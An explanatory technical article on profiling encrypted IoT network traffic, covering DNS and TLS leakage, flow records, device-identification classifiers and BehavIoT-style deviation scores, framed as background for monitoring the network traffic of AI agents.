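# Traffic profiling of IoT devices and its use for monitoring the network traffic of AI agents

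## What can an observer see when network traffic is encrypted?

Traffic profiling means working out what a machine is, or what it is doing, from the pattern of its network traffic, usually without reading any of the messages. Researchers have applied it extensively to Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are connected objects with a narrow purpose, such as cameras, plugs, bulbs and speakers. Because these devices do few things, they contact few servers and their traffic changes little from day to day. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys 303 publications on such traffic from January 2018 to June 2024. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next, also work over networks, and whoever runs one may want to know what it sends out. It is far from obvious that methods made for IoT devices would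 work for AI agents.

Most IoT traffic is encrypted. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) reports an unencrypted share of at most 10%, close to the under 13% that Ren and colleagues earlier reported for devices in the United States and the United Kingdom. A profile therefore has to rely on the information that encryption leaves visible, and there is a good deal of it.

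### One connection, from a smart plug to its server

Data crosses a network in packets, which are small blocks of bytes. Each packet has a header containing the numerical addresses (IP addresses) of the sender and receiver, along with port numbers that indicate the kind of service being used. Port 443 usually means encrypted web traffic, port 53 means a name lookup, and port 123 means clock setting. In *Network Traffic Characteristics of IoT Devices in Smart Homes*, Mainuddin, Duan and Dong (2021) recorded the traffic of ten IoT devices and five laptops, phones and tablets in one home. One of the IoT devices, an Amazon smart plug, sent its outside traffic to amazonaws.com, the domain of Amazon's cloud-hosting business, on ports 443 and 123. Suppose someone has just switched on a similar plug, and it contacts its server for the first time.

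The plug's software contains the server's name but not its address, so it sends a Domain Name System (DNS) query to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many clients. The resolver sends the full name to a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which in turn refer it to the domain's own servers. These supply the address, and the resolver sends it back to the plug. In ordinary DNS, anyone on the path can read these messages. Wicinski (2021) noted in *DNS Privacy Considerations* that almost all DNS traffic was still unencrypted, so the name leaks even when the connection that follows is secure. The best place to eavesdrop is between the device and the resolver, because an eavesdropper beyond the resolver misses the queries it answers from its cache.

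The plug and the server then perform the handshake of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current order of messages. The plug first sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of the material for a shared key. The ClientHello normally also contains the server's name, because one machine may host many sites. An observer can read all of this, and the list of ciphers can help to identify the software that sent it. The server replies with a ServerHello, which selects the cipher and supplies the other half of the key material. Everything after that is encrypted, including the server's certificate, which proves its identity.

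Encryption of the certificate is new in TLS 1.3. Version 1.2, which 82% of the 70 devices in the Chinese measurement used, sends the certificate unencrypted. Another 14% of the devices used their manufacturers' own protocols.

After the handshake, the plug and the server exchange encrypted records, such as a command to switch off, a confirmation, and a periodic "heartbeat" that keeps the connection open. An observer cannot read their content. But the protocol, in Rescorla's words, "does not hide the length of the data it transmits", and it cannot hide when a packet is sent or in which direction. Rescorla adds that traffic analysis is particularly easy when there are few possible messages to tell apart. The standard's example is a video server with a fixed catalogue, and a plug has far fewer possible messages than such a server has videos. Suppose the "off" command always takes 150 bytes inbound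 and the confirmation 90 bytes outbound (the sizes are made up). Someone who has once seen that pair of packets as the lamp went dark can recognise it the next time without breaking any encryption. An application can use TLS's padding mechanism to obscure the lengths of its records, but robust padding adds traffic and delay, and the protocol leaves the decision to the application's developers.

So the observer has two kinds of evidence, the destination and the traffic shape. The destination is the remote service that the plug contacts, identified by its domain name or address. The traffic shape is everything else the observer can measure, namely packet sizes, directions, timing and volume. Traffic that leaves a device, program or network is called egress.

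Few observers keep every packet. Most keep flows. A flow summarizes all the packets that two endpoints exchange over one connection, recording addresses, ports, times and byte counts. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) formally defines a flow more loosely, as a set of packets that pass a given point during a certain time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the two addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol. Strictly, these five identify one direction of a conversation, but many tools, including the one Mainuddin and colleagues used, combine the two directions.

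The rule for deciding where a flow ends is a convention, and it can change the data a lot. The tool in that home study originally cut flows off at 120 seconds. The researchers changed it to close a flow only after 120 seconds without traffic. One of their Logitech cameras then had exactly two flows over TCP, the usual protocol for lasting connections, in the day, each close to 24 hours long. The old rule would have split the same day into hundreds of flows. Flow counts from two studies are hardly comparable unless both used the same rule.

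### Hiding the destination

An observer can learn the destination from the DNS query, from the server name in the ClientHello, or from the IP address on every packet. Each of these has something that can obscure it:

- A content-delivery network serves many customers' sites from shared machines, so the address reveals the network's operator but not the site.
- Encrypted DNS hides the queried name from anyone on the wire, though not from the resolver, which must read it in order to answer.
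- Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name in the handshake, leaving only the provider's name in view.

Ordinary cloud hosting has much the same effect as a content-delivery network. All ten IoT devices in the home study sent TCP traffic to amazonaws.com, and for nine of them it was the only domain in the researchers' list of usual TCP destinations. An observer could tell hardly any of them apart by who owns the address, but could do much better with the full server name.

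Encrypted Client Hello became a standard in March 2026. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The client encrypts its real ClientHello with that key and wraps it in an outer one that contains only innocuous values. The provider's server decrypts the real ClientHello and, where necessary, relays the connection to the right site. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that this is not enough by itself, because an unencrypted DNS query still reveals the site's name, as does an IP address that belongs to a single site. Encrypted Client Hello also requires TLS 1.3, so devices limited to TLS 1.2 cannot use it. Many IoT devices probably still reveal the names of their destinations, but a profile built on those names works only as long as they do.

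### Where the observer stands

An observer can draw different conclusions from the same packets depending on where they capture them, mainly because devices share addresses. A home router gives each device a private address. When packets leave the home network, the router replaces these private addresses with the household's one public address, which is called network address translation (NAT).

| Place of observation | Smallest unit it can single out | What it misses |
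|---|---|---|
| The device or computer itself | One program | Other machines, and whatever malicious software on the machine conceals |
| Home or office gateway | One device, by its private address | Which program on the device sent the traffic |
| Internet provider | One household or office, by its public address | Which device sent the traffic, and anything that stays inside the local network |

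Most IoT research captures traffic at the gateway. Mainuddin and colleagues put open-source firmware on a Wi-Fi router, gave every device a fixed address, and started a new capture file for each device at midnight. The router also captured local traffic that an internet provider can't see. When the phone with a smart plug's companion app was on the home network, the app sent commands directly to the plug. When the phone was elsewhere, the commands went through the manufacturer's server. A plug controlled from inside the home may therefore look idle to the provider. The gateway also misses traffic sent over Bluetooth or Zigbee, a low-power radio protocol, unless it has special receivers.

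A gateway can sometimes read the content as well, by substituting its own certificate for the server's. This works only if the device does not verify the certificate, since a device that does will refuse to connect. In the Chinese study, 17 of 40 devices produced errors when the researchers replaced the certificate. The other 23 showed no reaction, which suggests that many of them do not verify certificates.

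The provider sees less, but can still learn something about individual devices. Jia and colleagues describe work by Ma and others that used the timing and pattern of packets to pick out individual devices behind a shared address. Wicinski mentions that header values such as the TCP window size differ between operating systems, which can help separate the devices' traffic. If the provider also runs the household's DNS resolver, it can read the queried names even when the queries were encrypted in transit. Most of the IoT devices in the home study, however, used Google's DNS server instead.

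Monitoring software on the device itself gives the most detail, since it can link a connection to the program that opened it and may read the data before encryption. Manufacturers rarely let anyone install such software on a smart plug, but installing it is routine on the kinds of laptops and servers that run AI agents.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent ("agent" for short) is software in which a language model, in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. Each pass through the loop begins with a model call, a request from the agent to the model that directs it, containing the task and whatever has happened so far. The model's reply may ask for a tool call, an action such as fetching a web page or running a command. The agent's software carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and makes the next model call. If a user asks for tomorrow's trains to Lyon,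 the agent might make one model call, fetch a timetable, and make a second model call to turn the timetable into an answer. With an agent on a laptop and a model hosted elsewhere, an observer at the gateway could see connections to the model's provider and to the timetable site, but would attribute both to the laptop, along with everything else its owner was doing. (What else such traffic contains comes later.)

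### Three different jobs

"Monitoring traffic" can refer to three different tasks. The first is to identify what is sending the traffic, using a fingerprint, which is a set of traffic features that distinguishes one sender from others. The second is to describe the sender's normal traffic, which gives a baseline for comparing new traffic. The third is to detect harm, such as a hijacked camera, stolen data, or an attack on someone else's server.

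An observer can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others. One camera in the home study sent more than 10 gigabytes in a single flow in one day, which was normal for a motion-triggered camera facing a fairly busy street but looks like a massive leak compared with the household's other cameras. Similarly, if a manufacturer moves its service to a new host, every plug it has sold departs from its baseline overnight, even though nothing bad has happened. Worse, a thief with the owner's password can watch a camera's live video through the manufacturer's own server, and the traffic may match both fingerprint and baseline perfectly.

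### Measuring how well a detector works

Studies of all three jobs report their results in the same few measures, which are easy to misread. For example, a detector for hijacked devices might check 10,000 device-days of traffic, where a device-day is one device's traffic over one day. The device is hijacked in 100 of these device-days. The detector flags 90 of those 100, along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

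- Recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 90/100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, is 99/9,900, or 1%.
- Precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 90/189, or about 48%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.62.

Even with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, more than half the alarms are false, because harmless days are so much more common than days with a hijacking. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here, because this detector scores 98.9% and one that never raised an alarm would score 99%. If only 10 of the 10,000 device-days involved a hijacking, the same detector would find nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 8%.

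Test results also depend on which devices the testers leave out. For example, a classifier that identifies device models might be given the same 10,000 device-days, with 2,000 of them from models absent from its training data. A closed-world test drops those 2,000, and the classifier might get 98% of the rest right. An open-world test includes them, and a classifier that has to pick a model it knows will get all 2,000 wrong, so its accuracy falls to 78%. It can do better only if it can answer "unknown", but then it will also give that answer for some familiar devices. Real homes and offices are open-world settings because people keep buying devices that no researcher has recorded.

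## How does traffic reveal which IoT device is on a network?

A device's traffic is harder to disguise than its MAC address or name, because the device needs that traffic to work. The first half of a MAC address, the hardware address of a network interface, identifies the company that registered it, which is often the maker of the network chip rather than of the device. In a laboratory with 28 IoT devices, described in *Classifying IoT Devices in Smart Environments Using Network Traffic Characteristics* (Sivanathan, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues, 2019), a Chromecast, a talking Barbie doll and an iHome power plug all had addresses registered to one company, AzureWave. About half of the 28 devices sent no name when they joined the network, and the baby monitor sent the name WBP-EE4C. Owners can also rename some devices, and malicious software can fake a MAC address.

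Identifying a device usually means working out its make and model, but it can also mean recognising a single unit or only a broad class such as cameras. *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning* (2026), a guide to common mistakes in the field, advises researchers to decide which of these they want to identify before choosing what to measure. Two plugs of the same model run the same software, so only details of their individual sessions could distinguish them.

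### From packets to a verdict

Nearly every study follows the same steps:

1. Researchers record the traffic of devices whose identity they already know, usually at the gateway.
2. Software sorts the packets by device, using the MAC address or the private IP address. The address only keeps each device's packets together, and the classifier never receives it.
3. The software cuts each device's traffic into pieces, such as hours, and computes a row of measurements, called features, for each piece.
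4. A learning algorithm receives most of the rows along with the right answers, and finds rules that connect the two. This is training.
5. The trained classifier receives rows that it has not seen before. For each one it returns a device name and, usually, a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator decides how much confidence is enough.

Sivanathan and colleagues at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) recorded the traffic of their 28 devices, plus some laptops, phones and a tablet, for 26 weeks from October 2016. They split the recordings into hours, which gave 50,378 rows. A Dropcam, which is always on, contributed 4,177 rows, while a blood-pressure monitor contributed only 13 because it sends nothing until someone uses it.

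### What a narrow purpose keeps stable

The traffic features that identify a device fall into a few groups. A device with one job has little room to vary in any of them, as the UNSW recordings show.

The first clue to a device's identity is which servers it contacts. The owner of a light bulb cannot use it to browse websites, and its firmware (the software built into the device) contains the names of the servers it needs. The LiFX bulb in the laboratory looked up only two domain names, one for its manufacturer's server and one for a public clock service. The Amazon Echo speaker looked up 30, while the laptops, phones and tablet together looked up almost 12,000. However, domain names do not always distinguish one device from another. Belkin's camera, motion sensor and power switch all contacted the same few Belkin domains.

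The intervals between DNS queries also help identify a device, because many devices repeat their lookups on a timer, while a laptop's lookups depend mostly on what its user opens. The bulb and the Echo sent queries every 5 minutes, a SmartThings hub every 10, a Netatmo weather station every 20 and the Belkin motion sensor every 30. Clock checks are also regular, occurring every minute on the Belkin switch and every 5 minutes on the bulb.

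Ports and protocols are stable because the manufacturer writes the software at both ends of the connection and can choose any port. The bulb used UDP port 56700, and an Awair air-quality monitor used port 8883. The study lists all the ports used by seven of the devices, and none of the seven used more than ten, compared with 2,382 for the laptops, phones and tablet.

Cipher suites are the encryption methods that a device offers in its ClientHello, in order of preference. The list comes from the encryption library in the firmware, so it should stay the same until an update replaces that library. Only 17 of the 28 devices used TLS, and an observer may wait a long time for a ClientHello even from one of those. The Dropcam, for example, opened a single connection when it started up and then kept it open. Different devices can also offer the same list, as an August doorbell sometimes offered the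 one that a Pixstar photo frame always used.

The amount of data per flow varies little because an IoT device has few things to report. Nearly half of the bulb's flows carried between 120 and 140 bytes, and over a third of the motion sensor's flows carried between 2,800 and 3,800 bytes.

A device's active and idle periods follow from the loops in its firmware. About half of the bulb's gaps between connections lasted 60 seconds, and 73% of the motion sensor's gaps lasted one second. The Echo had no typical gap because it keeps its connections open.

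*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) groups identification methods by the traffic features they use. Some use categories such as ports and TLS details, and others use statistics such as packet sizes and timing. Hybrid methods use both and are often more accurate, but they need more computing power.

### A plug, a camera and a laptop

The table shows what one hour of traffic might look like for three machines. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

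| Feature (illustrative values) | Smart plug | Camera | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names looked up | 2 | 5 | 140 |
| Usual gap between DNS queries | 300 s | 1,200 s | No regular gap |
| Server ports | 53, 123, 443 | 53, 123, 443, 3478 | 25 different ports |
| Different cipher-suite lists | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Data sent | 40 kB | 300 MB | 30 MB |
| Data received | 40 kB | 4 MB | 600 MB |
| Longest silence | 60 s | 2 s | 25 min |

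A learning algorithm might use many such hours to build a decision tree that first checks the number of domain names. If there are more than 20, the tree classifies the device as a laptop. Otherwise, it checks the amount of data sent and classifies the device as a camera if the amount is above 10 MB or a plug if it is below.

This tree works for the three columns above but fails on quieter hours. A motion-triggered camera facing an empty room might send only 50 kB, and the tree would label it a plug. It would also label a laptop a plug if the laptop slept through the hour, waking only to check for email. A second tree that checks the ports first would identify the camera correctly, because only the camera uses port 3478 without using dozens of other ports.

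A random forest takes advantage of this. It combines many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, by having them vote. If 71 out of 100 trees vote for "camera", the forest outputs "camera" with a confidence of 0.71.

### The 2019 classifier

A forest works well with quantities such as bytes and seconds, but there is no natural way to put a domain name on a scale. Sivanathan and colleagues therefore used two stages. The first stage has three small classifiers, one each for ports, domain names and cipher-suite lists. Each treats an hour of traffic as a "bag of words", which means that it counts how often every port (or name, or list) occurs and ignores the order. It then computes a score for every device and picks the highest:

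score(device) = P(device) × the product, over all words in the hour, of P(word | device)

A word that occurs twice counts twice. P(device) is the share of training hours that came from that device, and

P(word | device) = (1 + occurrences of the word in the device's training hours) / (N + occurrences of all words in those hours)

where N is the number of distinct words, 421 in the case of ports. Without the added 1, a single port that a device had never used before would reduce its score to zero.

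The formula can misidentify a device even when it uses a port that no other device uses. Only the blood-pressure monitor used port 8777, but the port classifier mistook it for a Ring doorbell in 80% of the monitor's test hours. For an hour with one DNS query and one connection to port 8777, the monitor's score is 0.0003 × 0.0203 × 0.0294, or about 1.8 in 10 million. The first factor is tiny because the monitor had so few training hours. The doorbell's score is 0.0097 × 0.0011 × P(DNS | doorbell), which is higher as long as the last factor exceeds 0.017. That factor is well above 0.017 because 465 of the doorbell's 486 hours contained a DNS query.

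The second stage, a random forest, corrected this. It receives the three classifiers' tentative answers and confidences, along with six numerical features: flow volume, flow duration, average rate, idle time, DNS interval and clock interval. The forest learned that the device was typically the blood-pressure monitor when the port classifier wrongly chose the doorbell, the cipher classifier wrongly chose the Dropcam and the domain classifier had low confidence. It classified all of the monitor's few test hours correctly.

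The classifier identified devices with 92.1% accuracy from ports alone, 79.5% from domain names alone and 36.2% from cipher suites alone. Accuracy with cipher suites was low mainly because most hours contained no ClientHello, and in those hours the classifier defaulted to predicting the Dropcam, the device with the most training data. Combining all three gave 97.4%, and adding the numerical features raised this to 99.88%. Flow volume, duration and rate alone gave 97.9%, so an observer who cannot see any server names might still identify most of these devices.

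The laptops, phones and tablet made up one extra class, "non-IoT". Without it, the classifier would have had to label every hour of laptop traffic as a camera, a bulb or some other IoT device. A classifier using only ports identified 74% of the non-IoT hours, and the full classifier identified 99.7%. But this class cannot be used to detect unknown devices, because it describes only the general-purpose machines in that laboratory. A new model of camera would not resemble those machines, and it might not resemble any of the 28 IoT devices either.

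The researchers suggest collecting more traffic whenever confidence is below 80%. They report that wrong answers always fell below that level, but their device-by-device results include a few wrong answers with confidences of 93% and 97%.

The 99.88% was achieved under favourable conditions, in a closed-world test with one set of devices in one laboratory. The researchers also split the hours at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the classifier could train on a device's traffic from two o'clock and be tested on its traffic from three o'clock. *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026), which tries to recognise devices soon after they are switched on, partly avoids this problem by keeping all the traffic from each start-up in either the training set or the test set. Busy devices also dominate the average. The Chromecast, with only 21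 hours of data, scored 87.5%. These limits also affect other work, since at least a dozen of the methods that Baena and colleagues tabulate use recordings from UNSW.

### Identification from the provider's side

An internet provider cannot sort packets by device, because NAT gives the whole household one address. In *Combining Stochastic and Deterministic Modeling of IPFIX Records*, Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues therefore classified each flow record separately. They recorded traffic from 29 devices in a Japanese test home in early 2020 and removed everything a provider could not see. About 70% of the nine million records were local traffic, and three devices produced only local traffic, which left 26 devices and about three million records.

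Each record has 28 features. Twenty-two come from eleven measurements, such as packet count, payload size and the gaps between packets, each taken once in each direction. The other six are yes-or-no entries for the kind of service, such as DNS or TLS. The researchers trained a random forest on the earlier weeks and tested it on the later ones, which is a harder test than a random split. Its average accuracy across devices was 82%.

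Accepting an answer only if its confidence was above the forest's average for that device during training raised this to 96%, but it also discarded 26% of the correct answers. Nearly all clock checks were exactly 76 bytes long whatever the device, so they were almost useless for identification, and the filter discarded 99% of them. Still, a device sends many flows, and the provider needs to recognise only a few. On most days the forest identified a device by about its second flow.

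Some high-confidence classifications were still wrong. The forest attributed 79% of one smart plug's accepted flows to an outdoor camera. Both devices used UDP port 10001, and the timing and number of the plug's packets had come to resemble the camera's since training.

To catch such errors, Pashamokhtari and colleagues added a second method based on services, meaning combinations of protocol and server port such as UDP/10001. In their training data, 410 of the 524 services were each used by only one type of device. However, the four most common services accounted for over 70% of flows, and 11 types of device had no unique service. For example, a Google Home speaker and a Sony speaker used the same set of services.

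Requiring both methods to agree reduced the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.1%, but it also reduced the share of active devices detected from 97% to 90%. A provider might accept the lower detection rate, since a false positive could mean warning a customer about a camera they do not own. Detection would be harder in a real household, because every device in the test had appeared in training and there was no class for the laptops and phones whose traffic would be mixed in.

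*Smart Surveillance* (Ryan, Paciente and colleagues, 2025) classified traffic from outside a router, including traffic from computers and phones. Its random forest reached 91%, but it only sorted traffic into broad categories such as surveillance and energy management.

### Learning the features automatically

In all these studies, people chose what to measure. Sivanathan, Mishra and colleagues, in *Real-Time and Trustworthy Classification of IoT Traffic Using Lightweight Deep Learning* (2025), left more of that choice to a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over a grid of numbers to find recurring patterns. The grid holds a device's last five flows, one per row, each cut off after a minute. Each row has 3,040 values, including the server's address and port, the size, timing and direction of the first ten packets, and up to 3,000 bytes of the packets' contents.

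Packet contents can help identify a device even when they are encrypted. In one packet position that the researchers examined, the first five bytes from a Samsung camera hardly varied, probably because they were the unencrypted header of a TLS record, which is five bytes long.

Keeping five flows together lets the network use their order. For example, after the LiFX bulb checked the time, it connected next to its own server on port 56700 in almost half of cases.

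The researchers trained the neural network on one week of traffic, tuned it on the next three days and tested it on the following seven weeks. It scored a macro F1 of 0.90 over 21 classes. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rarely used scale counts as much as a busy camera. Two much larger neural networks scored 0.72 and 0.74 on the same data. The smaller one also ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, where it classified at least 350 grids per second. A home gateway with similar hardware could plausibly do the same.

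Many of the model's errors involved traffic between two devices in the laboratory. The training data contained each of these flows twice, once under each device's name, so the model had to learn two labels for nearly identical data. When the researchers kept only the packets that each device sent, macro F1 rose to 0.94, and wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8 fell from 68,000 to 14,000. All of this traffic dates from 2016, so the result is weak evidence about devices on sale today.

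### Which services, and how often

A network of this kind gives an operator little explanation for its answers. Another line of work from UNSW returns to the services a device uses, which anyone can read from a flow record. *From Flows to Functions* (2025) found that 13 types of device used services in stable and distinguishable ways over a year and a half. In *Backend-Service Fingerprints* (2026), Azizi, Okui and colleagues extended the idea to 60 types and 50 million flow records. They treat the services that define a device separately from how actively the device uses them.

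A device's "service vocabulary" is the set of services it depends on. A camera that streams video directly to its owner's phone may also use thousands of random ports, and counting flows does little to separate these from the services it needs. One camera in the study needed DNS to work but used it for only 0.085% of its flows. However, it used DNS on 11% of the days it was active, while a random port rarely appears on more than a few days. The researchers therefore rank services by the share of active days on which they appear. The random ports cluster at the bottom of the ranking, and a gap separates them from the services that make up the vocabulary. Most devices have fewer than ten such services.

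The vocabulary narrows the list of candidates. If a device uses a port that appears in only one vocabulary, a single candidate may remain. Otherwise the method compares activity, which it measures as the share of five-minute slots in which each service appears. In one test period a Line Clova Wave speaker used TLS in 4.21% of slots and DNS in 4.21%. Two of the stored fingerprints were:

| Share of five-minute slots | TLS (TCP/443) | DNS (UDP/53) | Other service |
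|---|---|---|---|
| Clova speaker | 4.69% | 5.03% | TCP/80: 0.35% |
| Awair air-quality sensor | 16.67% | 17.19% | TCP/8883: 0.69% |

Cosine similarity, a standard measure that compares only proportions, wrongly matched the speaker to the air-quality sensor with a score of 0.9995, because each device uses TLS and DNS in about equal amounts. Azizi and colleagues instead divide the smaller value by the larger for each service and average the results. This method gives (4.21/4.69 + 4.21/5.03 + 0)/3 = 0.58 for the speaker's own fingerprint and 0.17 for the sensor's, so it identifies the speaker correctly.

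On recordings of 18 types of device from 2019 and 2020, the two steps together reached a macro F1 of about 0.94. Matching activity without first narrowing the candidates reduced average recall from 93% to 66%. On recordings of 52 types from 2022, the best macro F1 was only 0.73, even excluding four devices that had begun to use services absent from their vocabularies. Most of the errors were between products of the same manufacturer, such as different TP-Link cameras. Fingerprints of every kind lose accuracy as devices change. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies this problem using two years of traffic from 21 types of device.

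### A correct label on a compromised device

All these classifiers output the name of a device or a category. None of them has a label for a hijacked camera, so they will classify one either as a camera or as some other product.

When Sivanathan and colleagues launched flooding attacks on their Samsung camera, the classifier misidentified the camera and its confidence dropped from 100% to below 50%. They regard this as a reason for the operator to investigate. But a flood changes the volume and rate of traffic, which are among the features the classifier relies on most. An intruder who sends a few kilobytes through the camera's usual server would change them far less. Ryan and colleagues list the failure to consider compromised devices as a limitation of the 2019 study.

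A classifier can still recognize a device when its traffic changes greatly. On 14 April 2020, the Sony television in the Japanese test home produced 98,013 flows, about 17 times its usual number. The classifier of Pashamokhtari and colleagues still confidently assigned about 44,000 of them to the television. Those labels were correct, but an operator could not tell from them why the television was so busy. To judge whether such a day is a problem, the operator also needs a baseline for the television, either from past traffic or from the manufacturer's declaration of what the device should do.

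## How is a device's normal behaviour recorded and a departure from it detected?

A baseline learned from past traffic describes what a device did, including how often it communicated and how much data it exchanged, whereas a manufacturer's declaration states what the device is permitted to do, usually without giving quantities.

### Sorting traffic by its cause

In *BehavIoT*, Hu, Dubois and Choffnes (2023) tried to learn a baseline for nearly all traffic between a home's devices and the Internet, without decrypting it. They put 49 devices, including 11 cameras and 11 smart speakers, in a laboratory that resembles a studio apartment, and captured the traffic at its gateway. For five days nobody touched the devices, so everything they sent was background traffic. The researchers also operated 30 of the devices, repeating most actions at least 30 times, and labelled the resulting traffic by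 action, such as "lightbulb on". Finally, they spent a week running automations on 18 devices, including one that blinks a light when the doorbell rings.

A single flow can last for days, so the BehavIoT software cuts it wherever a second or more passes between packets. It then assigns each piece to one of three kinds of event:

- Periodic events, such as heartbeats, recur on a timer without any user involvement.
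- User events follow an action or a trigger, such as a voice command or someone walking past a camera.
- Aperiodic events are whatever remains.

To find the timers, the software groups the idle traffic by destination domain and protocol, then searches each group for traffic that repeats at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into repeating waves, identifies candidate periods. Autocorrelation then checks each candidate by measuring how closely the record matches a copy of itself shifted by that period. A TP-Link plug had three timers. It contacted its manufacturer's cloud every 236 seconds, and it looked up domain names and checked the time about once an hour. The median device had five timers, and the Echo Show 5, a speaker with a screen, had 31.

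Timers alone are not accurate enough to label new traffic, because congestion delays packets. The software therefore also labels an event as periodic if its packet sizes and timings closely resemble those of periodic events in the idle recording.

For user events, the researchers trained random forests on the labelled actions, and these classifiers identified the action correctly 98.9% of the time. But for 13 of 18 devices the classifiers could not distinguish "on" from "off", typically because the two messages had the same length, so the software treats the pair as one action. It also missed 72% of the user events on a SmartThings hub, whose commands look much like its background traffic.

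Across these recordings, 97% of traffic events were periodic, 2.3% came from user actions and 0.7% were aperiodic. Because these are shares of events, a long video upload counts no more than a heartbeat message. The five days when the devices were deliberately left idle must also have raised the periodic share somewhat. Some of the aperiodic traffic did run on a timer, but at intervals too long for a five-day recording to reveal. Echo speakers, for instance, check for updates every 24 hours or more.

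### Links between devices

Hu and colleagues built a second model that covers the whole home, because a baseline for a single light bulb cannot show that the bulb normally comes on just after a camera detects motion. They grouped user events into sequences, starting a new sequence whenever more than a minute passed between events. They then used Synoptic, a tool for debugging distributed systems, to merge the sequences into a probabilistic state machine. Each state is an event, such as "bulb on", and each transition has a probability, such as a 90% chance that "bulb on" follows "camera detects motion".

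The week of automations produced 209 sequences with 701 events. The state machine condensed these into 35 states and 211 transitions, while laying the sequences side by side would have taken 710 states. It correctly recorded an automation the researchers had set up, in which a Ring camera controlled a Gosund bulb. It also contained a link they had not known about, between two adjacent cameras that kept detecting motion one after the other.

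### Three deviation scores

BehavIoT compares new events with the baseline using three scores. The periodic-event score measures how overdue a periodic event is:

score = log(|T₀ − T| / T + 1)

T is the event's usual period and T₀ is the time since it last occurred. An event that arrives on time scores 0. The researchers set the threshold at 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, which the score reaches when T₀ is five times T. The TP-Link plug would therefore trigger an alarm after about 20 minutes without contacting the cloud, or after five hours without checking its clock. An event that arrives early scores at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the score can detect silence but not extra traffic.

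The short-term score measures how unlikely one sequence of user events is:

score = 1 − log P

P is the product of the probabilities of all transitions in the sequence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of sequences start with the camera, the bulb follows the camera 90% of the time, and the sequence ends after the bulb 50% of the time. Then P is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the score is 2.7. Now suppose a kettle comes on after the camera instead of the bulb, which has never happened before. The software gives this new transition a small probability, say 0.001, rather than zero. If the other two factors are unchanged, the score rises to 9.5. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average score of the training sequences.

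The long-term score shows whether a familiar transition has become more or less common. It is the absolute value of

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the transition's probability in the baseline, p is its share in the new traffic, and n is the number of times its first event occurred. If one voice activation of a speaker led straight to another in 10% of cases during training, but in 20% of the next 50 cases, z is about 2.4. That exceeds 1.96, the limit for 95% confidence. The score is meant for faults such as a speaker that keeps recording by mistake, where each recording looks normal by itself.

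None of the three scores covers aperiodic events. If a hijacked camera opened one connection to an attacker's server, BehavIoT would probably label the connection aperiodic and leave the scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues suggest that operators investigate or block aperiodic traffic, since devices can usually work without it.

### Eighty-seven days of ordinary use

From December 2021 to February 2022, 40 people could use the laboratory as they liked. BehavIoT detected 177 deviations in those 87 days, or about two per day. The periodic-event score accounted for 137 of them, the long-term score for 36 and the short-term score for four.

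Several of the deviations began when someone moved a Wyze camera to a place with more motion. The camera activated more often, which raised the long-term score even though the software was not designed to detect a moved camera. Another group of deviations occurred when researchers on a different project gave an Echo Spot speaker 50 voice commands within half an hour. Eight more occurred on one day after researchers reset a bulb and a SwitchBot hub and misconfigured them. Most of the silences that Hu and colleagues explain came from network outages or from coworkers borrowing devices, but the SwitchBot hub also kept switching off because of a malfunction they could not explain.

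In all these cases the software detected a change, and a person had to work out the cause. Detecting the change is still useful, particularly for the camera, since a camera in a new position may be filming people who do not expect it. An operator could detect an outage more simply. Hu and colleagues do not say how many of the 177 deviations were worth investigating or how many real changes the software missed, so readers cannot calculate the software's precision or recall.

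The BehavIoT researchers also report no attacks during the 87 days. To test whether BehavIoT could detect suspicious behaviour, they edited recorded sequences of events, for example by adding kettle and speaker activity after the owner had left home. It detected every edited case, but the researchers had designed the edits to resemble the changes its scores measure.

### One model per device, tested on attacks

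Sivanathan, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman tested a learned baseline against real attack traffic in *Detecting Behavioral Change of IoT Devices using Clustering-Based Network Traffic Modeling*. They trained a separate model for each device, using only that device's normal traffic, so an operator can retrain one model without changing the others.

Once a minute, the network switch reports how many packets and bytes each device has exchanged in eight categories, such as outgoing DNS queries, incoming clock replies and other traffic from the Internet. For each category, the software computes the average packet size and the data rate over the last one, two, four and eight minutes. This gives 64 numbers per minute, which the software condenses to between 9 and 20. The numbers do not include server names, so a connection to a new server can be detected only if it changes the packet sizes or data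 rates.

Each minute is a point in a space with up to 20 dimensions. The K-means algorithm sorts about a month of normal points into 128 to 512 clusters, depending on the device. The software draws a sphere around the centre of each cluster, just large enough to hold the nearest 97.5% of its points. It then finds the nearest cluster for every new minute and treats the minute as normal if it falls inside that cluster's sphere.

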